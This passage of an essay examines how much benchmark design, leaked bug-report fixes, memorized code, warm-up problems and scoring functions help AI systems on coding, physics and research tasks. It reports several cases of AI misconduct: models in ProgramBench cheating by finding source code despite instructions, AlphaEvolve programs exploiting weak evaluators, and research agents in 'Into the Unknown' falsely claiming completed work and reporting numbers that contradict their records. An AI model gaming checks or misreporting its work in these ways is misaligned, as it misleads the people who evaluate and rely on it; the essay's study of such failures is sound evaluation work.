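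Langley later accepted the factual point but drew a different conclusion from it. In a 2000 paper, *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery*, he identified five ways people influence a discovery program: they formulate the problem, engineer the representation, prepare the data, adjust and run the algorithm, and interpret the output. He recommended this involvement as the best way to use such software. He was surely right for scientists who want a result, but anyone measuring what the program can do alone should report each of the five as help alongside the result.

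The critics were right that BACON's success is evidence only about finding a formula after someone has chosen the variables. They did not show that choosing the variables was most of the discovery, because nobody measured how often solvers succeed when that choice isn't made for them. Qin and Simon could have given a second group of students the same two columns hidden among 30 others, such as brightness, color and the dimensions of Kepler's nested solids, and a third group the raw observations. Comparing these groups' success rates with the original four in 14 would have shown how much of the discovery had already been done in preparing the table.

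## Solutions revealed in coding tests

Researchers who build coding tests usually take their problems from public bug reports. People write these reports to get bugs fixed, so a helpful report explains what is wrong and how to repair it. A test built from a more helpful report measures less of an AI's ability, because the AI has less to work out for itself.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, the best known of these tests, came out in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers had already resolved. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. It then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which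 must pass two groups of hidden tests. One group fails on the old code and passes once the issue is resolved, and the other checks that everything else still works.

Issues differ in how much of the solution they give away. One issue about Django, a toolkit for building websites, is titled "ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The title names the function to change and the condition to check, and the developers' fix was two lines that make the function stop early when the username or password is missing. An issue about SymPy, a mathematics library, explains that a function for solving equations misses the root x = 0 because it never checks for a particular case. The model still has to write the check, but the issue already gives the diagnosis. Other issues quote the faulty line, include an error message that names the file, or propose the new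 code.

If the model can read the tests, they can reveal as much of the solution as the issue does, because they define what the new code must do and often name its functions. SWE-bench avoids this by hiding the tests from the model.

### The dispute over SWE-Bench+

In 2024, Reem Aleithan and colleagues tried to measure how often coding problems gave away their solutions. They compared the developers' patches with passing patches that GPT-4 had written using an agent harness called SWE-agent. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), they found that the issue or its comments contained the solution in 32.67% of cases, and that another 31.08% had passed only because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups lowered the success rate from 12.47% to 3.97%.

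Critics objected that the models never saw the comments. Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models received the `hints_text` field, which holds the comments in SWE-bench's data. But the benchmark's creators have said on GitHub that leaderboard entries may not use that field in any way, and that their original paper never mentions using it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) likewise lists only the code and the issue's title and body as the model's input. A fix that appeared only in the comments therefore did not help GPT-4, unless SWE-agent used the field in violation of the rules.

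The objection is right about the comments, but it doesn't refute the finding, since at least one of the paper's examples has the solution in the issue itself. Aleithan's later thesis, also called *SWE-Bench+*, revised the figures to 33.47% for leaks and 24.70% for weak tests, with a remaining success rate of 4.58%. Its leak figure still counts solutions given in comments, as well as fixes revealed only indirectly. Neither the original leak figure nor the revised one gives the share with leaks in the issue text alone, which could be well below a third.

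The fall in the success rate is also exaggerated. Both sets of percentages fit a sample of 251 patches, but 12.47% of 2,294 tasks is 286, so the calculation seems to count the other 35 successes as failures. Applying the original percentages to all 286 would give a success rate of 4.5%. More importantly, the calculation counts every leaked success as a failure, although GPT-4 might have solved some of those tasks without the leak. Checking this would require removing the suggested fixes and running the model again.

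### Remembering the fix

A model may also know a fix because it saw the project's code in training. Researchers try to detect this kind of contamination by giving the model too little information to work out the answer. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models the text of an issue and asked which files the fix would change. They used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, and issues from other popular Python projects. In a second condition, the models also received a list of the project's files. The results for Claude 3.5 were as follows:

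| Source of issues | Named every file, issue only | Named at least one, issue only | Named at least one, with file list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% | 84% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% | 74% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues emphasize the first column, where the gap is largest. But the results in that column depend on how many files each fix changes, and the difference between 12% and 43% suggests that many BeetleBox fixes change several. The second column is a better comparison, and its gap is still substantial. The gap mostly closes in the third column, where Claude did slightly better on the January issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Much of Claude's advantage in the other columns may therefore have come from knowing the file names in Django and similar projects, rather than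 from remembering particular fixes. Some issues also name the file, so a correct answer can come from hint leakage instead of memory.

The same doubts apply to an earlier study by Shanchao Liang and colleagues. Given only the text of the issue, OpenAI's o3 model identified the faulty file in 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but models reached at most 53% on projects outside the benchmark.

OpenAI found more direct evidence by using GPT-5, which had the answers, to probe three other models for up to 15 turns per task. Given only the identification number of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the developers' fix, including the line numbers. The identification number contains no hint about the bug, so the model must have memorized the answer.

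*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a graded version of this test. The model first sees the task's number and a few pieces of the issue, then receives the rest in rounds, from general to specific. The researchers record whether it recalls the affected file, the logic of the repair or the patch itself. A correct detail given in the first round is much better evidence of memory than one given after the model has read the whole issue.

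Word-for-word copying seems uncommon. The SWE-bench team found that the average submission matched the developers' fix exactly in 6.7% of Verified tasks, and some of those fixes are so short that a model could match them by chance. However, a model can benefit from remembering a fix even if it doesn't reproduce it exactly.

### When the issue leaves out too much

Some issues instead leave out information needed to pass the tests. One asks for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to use type information when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue. A model that solves the problem fails the tests if it gives its function a different name.

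OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove tasks like this. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. It later audited 138 that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behavior that the issue did not mention. The rate for all 500 is probably lower, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed. Even if every other task is sound, about 16% of the 500 are faulty, more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

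A vague issue gives an advantage to a model that remembers the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. On tasks like this, a higher score may only mean that a model was trained on more of the project's history.

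Removing vague tasks can also make leaked solutions more common. Brand and Denain point out that the review left a sample biased toward clearly written issues with well-defined solutions. An issue that proposes a fix is more likely to pass such a review than one that only describes a symptom, so the share of tasks with a leaked solution probably went up.

### Adding the missing details

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix vague issues instead of discarding them. It rewrites the issues, adds a list of requirements based on the hidden tests, and gives the names of any classes and functions the tests expect. Its 1,865 tasks involve much larger changes, averaging 107 lines across four files.

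Deng and colleagues give the example of a request for Open Library, an online book catalog, to use Google Books when Amazon has no information about a book. The requirements name the function the model must write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. They also specify when the system should turn to Google Books and what it should do if the search returns more than one book. A programmer who had only the original request would have had to make these decisions as part of solving the problem. The requirements therefore give away part of the solution, even though they contain no code and Deng and colleagues say that they never leak solutions.

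Deng and colleagues also ran two models without the added details. GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. By these overall rates, the details gave GPT-5 about 1.6 bits and Claude about 1.5. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to correct solutions that failed because the tests required something else. This surely explains some of it, but the models may also have written worse solutions without the guidance. The experiment can't separate these two causes, because the same tests graded both conditions. Experienced programmers could separate them by judging whether the rejected patches work.

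The added details did not make all the tasks fair either. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some still had prompts that left out necessary information or tests that were too strict, while others had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that top score must come from broken tasks.

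### Are suggested fixes realistic?

Brand and Denain argue that a suggested fix does not make a task unfair. Programmers often propose fixes when they report bugs, and many projects ask them to, so Brand and Denain regard the leaked solutions as "features of real bug reports, not flaws in the benchmark design".

Coding tests can reasonably include suggested fixes if they are meant to measure how well an AI maintains software. A company that wants to know whether an AI can handle the reports its programmers receive should test it on similar reports, including any suggested fixes. The proportion of reports with suggested fixes still matters, because a score from a test with many of them will overstate how well the AI would do at a company whose customers just write that the page won't load.

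If an issue identifies the cause of a bug, solving it is not evidence that the AI can diagnose faults, because the person who reported the issue did the diagnosis. This is true however common such reports are in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a system can infer fixes from ordinary bug reports, since a leaked solution changes the task. A tester could keep both kinds of issue and still measure diagnosis by reporting separate scores for issues with and without a suggested fix.

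*Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) withheld the issue reporting the bug and asked agents to find and fix bugs in the files they were given. On a subset of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the recorded bug 59% of the time with the issue and 26% without it, while GLM-5.2 fell from 58% to 17%. Measured as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two success rates, the benefit of having the issue was about 1.2 bits for Claude and 1.8 for GLM-5.2.

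Even without the issue, the agents had a lot of help. Li and colleagues gave them a list of files to inspect, taken from the developers' fix, which typically changed one file in a project of about 900. Compared with choosing a file at random, that list provides almost 10 bits of information. They also asked GLM-5.2 to review two whole projects with ten recorded bugs each, and it fixed none of the 20. When it reviewed the same projects a few files at a time, it fixed three.

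These scores probably underestimate the agents' ability to find bugs, because an agent that finds a different real bug but misses the recorded one still fails. In 75% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote working tests that reproduced every bug it claimed to have found, according to another model. A model's judgment is weaker evidence than a developer's fix, but it suggests that some failures came from finding a different bug.

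### Coding tests in late 2026

The SWE-bench family is much less trusted than it was. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after its audit. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says the 113 problems in DeepSWE, a newer test, are harder to diagnose.

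*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) goes further by removing both the issue and the source code. It gives an agent a working program and its user documentation, and asks for new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. The agent can run the original but can't read its code, and it has to choose the programming language, the files and the structure. Hidden tests compare only what the two programs do, so a correct solution can't fail because a function has the wrong name. In May 2026, none of nine models reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

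ProgramBench therefore reveals much less than SWE-bench about how to write the code, but more about what the code should do. An agent that is unsure how the program should handle some input can run the original program and see. This avoids the problem of vague issue descriptions without adding hints about the design, though the agent still has to work out which inputs to try.

The original code is also public, so an agent with internet access can look it up. When the researchers allowed access but told the models not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for finding the source code. The standard version of the test therefore blocks internet access. A model may still remember the code from training, and the researchers tried to limit this by requiring a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for two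 Claude models but rose for all three GPT models, so the experiment did not settle how much memory had helped.

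## Warm-up problems, starter code and scoring rules

A tester can make a question easier without rewording it, for example by adding a simpler problem to try first, background reading, a program to improve or a rule for scoring attempts.

### The black hole equation

In 2025, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro a question that he had recently answered himself. It concerned waves around a rotating black hole that don't change over time and look the same all the way around the axis. They obey the equation

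∂/∂r [Δ ∂ψ/∂r] + ∂/∂x [(1 − x²) ∂ψ/∂x] = 0, where Δ = r² − 2Mr + a².

Here ψ is the strength of the wave, r measures distance from the black hole, x is the cosine of the angle from the axis, M is the black hole's mass and a measures its spin. A symmetry of the equation is a transformation that turns every solution into another solution. Lupsasca had found three unexpected symmetries, one of which helps explain why a steady tidal force does not deform a black hole.

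Bubeck and colleagues include Lupsasca's account of the experiment in the same collection as the gradient descent case. GPT-5 Pro thought for about five minutes and wrongly answered that the equation had no symmetries beyond trivial scalings. Lupsasca then opened a new conversation and asked for the symmetries of the corresponding equation in flat space, where there is no black hole. The model found them all in ten and a half minutes. He then repeated his original question in the same conversation, and the model answered correctly after 18 minutes.

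### Why the easier problem helped

Setting M and a to zero removes the black hole. If ρ is the distance from the axis and z is the height along it, the equation becomes

∂²ψ/∂ρ² + ∂²ψ/∂z² + (1/ρ) ∂ψ/∂ρ = 0.

Two of the equation's symmetries are easy to see. It contains no fixed height or size, so sliding a solution along the axis or enlarging it gives another solution. The third symmetry is less obvious and combines a slide with turning space inside out around a point.

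The black hole equation seems to have none of these symmetries, because the mass sets a definite size and the coefficients change from place to place. But if we define

ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)) and z = (r − M)x,

it turns into the flat equation exactly. The three symmetries that Lupsasca had found are the flat ones rewritten in terms of r and x. Once GPT-5 Pro had solved the warm-up, the only thing missing was this change of coordinates. Lupsasca thought the model might have found such a change, or might have guessed that the flat symmetries had counterparts around a black hole.

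The warm-up's representation helped too. Lupsasca wrote the flat equation in terms of ρ and z, the coordinates in which the two equations match.

Simplifying a problem does not usually work this well. A perfect sphere looks the same after any rotation, so someone who studied it first would expect symmetries that a dented sphere lacks. Lupsasca already knew the answer, so he could tell that removing the black hole would preserve the symmetries that mattered. The warm-up may not have been his idea, however. According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, got him to prime the model with a textbook problem. Anyone can suggest trying an easier case first, but picking one with the same structure takes knowledge of the subject.

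### One failure and one success

Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up had mattered, and the mathematics makes that plausible. But he reported only one attempt without it and one with it. If the model's chance of success was p both times, a failure followed by a success would happen with probability p(1 − p). This is 25% when p is one half, so the result would not be surprising even if the warm-up did nothing.

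Repeated runs could show how much the warm-up helps. A tester could start 20 new conversations with the black hole question alone and 20 with the flat-space problem first. If the model succeeded in 2 of the first 20 and 16 of the second, the warm-up would be worth about 3 bits. Another 20 conversations could begin with an unrelated symmetry problem, to check whether any practice or extra thinking helps as much. In a final 20, the tester could just advise the model to try a simpler case first. If that worked nearly as well as the flat-space problem, the model could choose its own warm-up and only needed the reminder.

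### How the warm-up disappeared

OpenAI's *How Alex Lupsasca learned to trust AI for real physics* (2026) omits the failed attempt and the warm-up. In this version, Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro the equation "with minimal guidance" and it returned the symmetries after about 18 minutes. The guidance was only one short question, but the model had failed without it. With the warm-up included, the total time was nearly 29 minutes.

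Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) likewise mentions neither the failure nor the warm-up. Latent Space includes both, although it gives the time as 11 minutes. OpenAI had been more careful when it announced the original collection in November 2025, listing sensitivity to warm-up problems among GPT-5's limitations. Someone who read only the later article would reasonably think the model had solved the problem on its own.

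### Background reading for the AI co-scientist

Background material can help much as a warm-up problem does. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of language model agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London asked it how pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs spread between species of bacteria.

The answer depends on how viruses infect bacteria. Each virus has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. A cf-PICI has genes for making a head but none for making a tail. Penadés and Costa had found that its heads pick up tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species of bacteria.

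The AI co-scientist produced five hypotheses in two days. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) reported that the top-ranked one matched the mechanism found in the laboratory. The scientists had kept their result secret while they applied for a patent, so contamination is unlikely.

Sources differ on what the system received. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says it received Costa's research question, introduction and references. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* calls the input "only minimal background information". Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says simply that Penadés "described the problem".

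In an interview republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés acknowledged how much earlier research had established, calling the case a perfect test because "everything was there". Biologists had known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a virus can infect, that viruses produce spare tails, and that heads from one mutant can join tails from another. They also knew that cf-PICIs needed tails from somewhere.

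His team had missed the answer because they assumed that particles left an infected cell complete, with their tails attached. When the particles failed to infect other bacteria, they blamed the bacteria and tried many other strains. They made the breakthrough when a student deleted dormant viruses from a bacterium one at a time. Removing one of them stopped the transfer even though the cf-PICI was still active, which suggested that one virus activates it and another supplies the tail.

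The co-scientist did not have to overcome those years of misleading experiments. It received a question about spreading between species, in a field where everyone knew that tails determine which species a virus can enter. Penadés and Costa also knew the answer when they gave the co-scientist the introduction and references, so they may have favored relevant facts without meaning to.

The scientists had some good replies. In Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés said they had deliberately given the co-scientist the same questions they had explored themselves. They also gave the same input to other AI systems, and none produced the right answer. At least one found the scientists' own paper after it appeared online and still got the answer wrong. So the background did not make the answer obvious. But every system received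 the same background, so the comparison shows only that the co-scientist used it better than the others did, not how much it helped.

Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge. She objected more to the Google study, calling it "more of a showcase paper" because it gave few technical details and needed too many resources for other scientists to repeat it easily.

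The co-scientist's other answers suggest that it depended heavily on what the literature already suggested. When Penadés asked how the infectious particles formed, it failed to work out that heads and tails join outside the cell, and he thought the reply was "crap". The team later tried a second unpublished result, about why plasmids (small loops of DNA that move between bacteria) lack a sequence that would let viruses carry them. The team's answer was that plasmids do better if they don't move too much. But most papers treat plasmids as selfish, and the co-scientist's hypotheses followed that view and were wrong. Penadés then gave it a substantial hint by telling it that it was ignoring another possibility.

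A better test would give the system the question in three versions: alone, with the original introduction, and with an introduction written by a biologist who did not know the answer.

### Starting from working code

Tests of programming and AI research often help the solver by providing code. RE-Bench, which the evaluation group METR released in 2024, has seven machine learning research tasks for comparing AI agents with human experts. Each task comes with a working starting solution and a scoring function. In one task, the starting solution is a script that fine-tunes a language model, and the solver has to make it run faster without changing the result.

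Scores are adjusted so that the starting solution gets 0 and METR's strong reference solution gets 1, which means an agent gets no credit for leaving the starting code unchanged. But an agent that scores 0.5 has benefited from that code and from METR's decisions about what to improve and how to measure it. The NanoGPT speedrun gives agents the same kind of help, and o3-mini's results there were much worse without the human record holder's code.

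The human experts received the same starting solutions as the agents, so RE-Bench can fairly compare the two at improving existing code. It does not test whether either could have set up the project.

### Turning a question into a score

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, shows how much research can go into a scoring function. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function, or evaluator, that scores any candidate program. A language model modifies the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best become the basis for the next round. A run can take days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

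If V(p) is the score of a program p, AlphaEvolve is looking for

p* = argmax V(p),

the program with the highest score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this formula to point out an obvious limitation: such systems can only work in fields that have evaluators. Once someone has written V, an open question has become a search. Everything the user cares about has to be in V, because the system will not look for anything else.

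Two evaluators can have the same best solution but differ greatly in how much they help the search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. The simplest evaluator would count the cylinders that touch, but then a near miss would score no better than a wide gap. Georgiev and colleagues instead used the distances between the cylinders, so the score improved as the cylinders moved closer together, and the search was faster and more successful.

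Finding such a score can take mathematical judgment. Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. One wanted to cut all the edges of a figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional version of planes) as possible. The search had stalled because the number of hyperplanes didn't show whether it was getting closer. The mathematician suggested giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that solutions that cut 99% of them can look very different from ones that cut them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team then proposed a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still preferring complete ones.

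A poor evaluator can also reward the wrong thing. One program raised its score by redefining what the length of a list meant. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit evaluators that checked only selected points for a condition that was supposed to hold everywhere. The users had to notice that these high scores were worthless and rewrite the evaluator. Bäuerle and colleagues found that the 11 mathematicians usually ran more than one experiment on a problem, and more than 2,300 in total, an average of over 200 each. Much of the mathematicians' work was finding out how to state what they wanted.

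A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof of any theorem that someone has stated formally, so nobody has to design a new measure of success for each problem. But it gives no partial score for an almost correct proof, which makes it less helpful for guiding the search for a correct one. When AlphaEvolve solves a problem, more of the credit may belong to the person who designed the score than when a system finds a proof that Lean accepts.

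### Expert advice and a single number

AlphaEvolve's users can also put advice in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that insightful expert advice almost always led to significantly better results, and that experts in a problem's subject always did much better than other users. They don't give figures. Experts may also write better evaluators, so the advice may not explain the whole difference between experts and other users.

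One direct comparison used a problem about Nikodym sets. The problem is set in a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime number. A Nikodym set is a collection of points such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points are all in the collection. The aim is to make the collection as small as possible. Mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points.

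| What AlphaEvolve received | What it found |
|---|---|
| No hint | Sets that leave out a number of points proportional to q log q |
| The statement that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) is possible | At first, sets that leave out a fixed fraction of q^(3/2) points; eventually, several of the stated size |

For q = 10,201 (101²), q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000. Constant factors also affect the actual numbers, but the gap keeps growing as q increases.

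The hint gave only a size that someone could achieve, not a construction. Bubeck had the same kind of knowledge when he chose the gradient descent paper. The Nikodym comparison suggests that such knowledge can help a solver a great deal, but Georgiev and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated the comparison, so some of the difference could be luck. The formula may also have given away part of the method. Because q is a perfect square, q^(3/2) is q times the whole number √q, which might lead a model to known constructions that use a smaller number system with √q elements.

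Advice can also restrict a search. Georgiev and colleagues observed that AlphaEvolve searches for the best result it can get from the advice while keeping the advice's main idea. Bad advice could therefore limit the solutions it finds, much as students who read the fortress story proposed fewer solutions of other kinds.

### Can models supply their own help?

Models can learn to choose a warm-up problem and write an evaluator. If a model can do both without being asked, having a person do them saves it some time but adds little to what it can achieve.

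The evidence for warm-ups has become much stronger since 2025. In early 2026, Lupsasca and four colleagues used GPT-5.2 Pro on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. The physicist Andrew Strominger, one of the four, had chosen a problem that was hard to solve but easy to state clearly, and Alfredo Guevara had already worked out a very complicated formula. Latent Space reports that the model found a special case in which the formula became simple. OpenAI's announcement credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the final formula but says "we identify" the special case, so it is unclear who chose it.

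The team then used the solved gluon problem as a warm-up for a harder one about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) presents the result as an extension of the gluon work. People chose the analogy between the two problems, but according to Latent Space, ChatGPT kept proposing the next calculation and Lupsasca mostly agreed. ChatGPT also brought in techniques that the gluon problem had not needed.

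OpenAI's October 2026 results are better evidence because most came from a single prompt, so nobody could suggest an easier case when the agent got stuck. A model that solves open problems this way almost certainly has to find useful special cases and intermediate steps for itself. It would be surprising if a current model still needed Lupsasca's warm-up.

Models can write evaluators too, though the evidence that they can do it alone is weaker. The version of AlphaEvolve that the 11 mathematicians used has one agent that drafts the starting program and the evaluator from a short description, and another that looks for loopholes. One mathematician said they would have got nowhere if they had had to write the code themselves. But both agents relied on instructions the AlphaEvolve team wrote from experience, and the first drafts were often wrong. Loopholes still appeared during the runs, and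 the mathematicians had to recognize them by comparing the results with what they had meant to ask.

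## Tests that leave more of the question open

The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve spent much of their time working out what to ask it for. In several recent tests, the AI has to do some of this work itself. The least open of these leave out only the findings in a medical case, and the most open leave out the research question.

A written-up medical case gives away a lot, because its author has already decided which symptoms and test results matter. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes a test that removes this help from 304 cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine. The solver decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis, and a language model with access to the full case reveals findings only when the solver asks for them. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that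 Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. Doctors diagnosed 36% correctly with reference materials and 22% without, but they were generalists, and hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists. The solver also still knows that each case has a diagnosis.

### Designing the experiments

Research taste, as Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it, includes choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test covers the design and interpretation of experiments, but a person still chooses the problem. (It is not the similarly named test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, where models judge pairs of research proposals.)

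The model under test describes an experiment in words, and another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of computation on one H100 processor or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks come from AI research and include selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. For each task, the model under test receives the goal, the data and a score for every attempt.

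Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and compared models with the best expert attempt. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, but the figure hardly changes when only the other seven are counted. Each run cost about $280, compared with $9,100 for an expert.

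The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ greatly between them. The tasks also seem to reward good combinations of known methods more than invention. When Claude Fable 5.0 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, it found none with a component new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, so the lack of new components probably reflects the tasks more than the models.

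In a further experiment on four of the TasteVal tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and stopped showing them scores for their attempts. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Knowing the measure of success seems to have roughly doubled the models' efficiency, although neither fall was statistically significant with only four tasks. The experts had known how the scoring worked, so the comparison behind the lower figures is unfair to the models.

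Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden data would be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data as a test, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. The ordinary version of the task would not have revealed this difference, because it includes a good test.

### Following a scientist's direction

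The agents in *Into the Unknown* have to plan the experiments, run them and write a paper. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, chose the 15 research directions, and about half have no single number to improve. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question. But the agent also receives a list of conditions the scientist thinks a successful paper must meet.

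Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition. An AI judge found that 114 of them failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed work. Some of these failures began with careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing results against the schedule instead of the plan, so it reported that all 41 runs were complete.

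The score of zero probably makes the agents look worse at science than they were. A paper fails if it misses a single item, and 128 of the 135 had inadequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed the scientific targets. If 90% of the items had been enough, GPT-6 Astra would have met the scientists' success conditions on four of its 15 papers. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there is no human score for comparison, and some of the aims may be impossible. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is a reason to be cautious about its first place. But the false claims are hard to excuse, because the instructions required every number to match the records.

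### Answering an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up. Those researchers wrote out the questions for the agents and later graded the results as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

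One question was whether the personality traits of a language model can be measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to design an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The authors tried not to hint at promising approaches, but they still gave away a good deal. For the personality question, they ruled out the main alternative to changing the weights and listed three results to produce. For the alarm, they listed four properties of the models that a good design should exploit.

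Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model calls, and additional computing time for experiments. The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas, and the agents handled nearly all the engineering without help. But the agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper concluding that no approach of that kind could work. AI reviewers repeatedly criticized the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their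 $3,000 unspent.

So a good question was not enough, even for agents with sensible first ideas about how to answer it. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to decide whether the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak, and may have to restate the problem. The person who sets the question can't do all of this in advance, because it depends on the results.

The same model did much better on TasteVal. Opus 4.8 received a score for every attempt and was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78), roughly level with them. This suggests that a clear measure of success helped it a great deal, but the standard of comparison also differed, because TasteVal's experts had the same 40 hours of computation as the model, while the NeurIPS authors had spent months on their papers.

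Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent harness, Codex. They saw many of the same failures, though this agent did find a dataset with real changes in the data. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the final experiments. They do not report a score from the paper's author for this run, so it is better evidence for their account of how agents fail than for the grades.

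Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of them doubt AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that they disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgment or something else. They plan to test more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Stronger models than these are already available, so the two rejections are better evidence about mid-2026 agents than about current ones.

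### Deciding what to test

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code but no suggested gap, direction or hypothesis. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of several copies. Other agents then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last.

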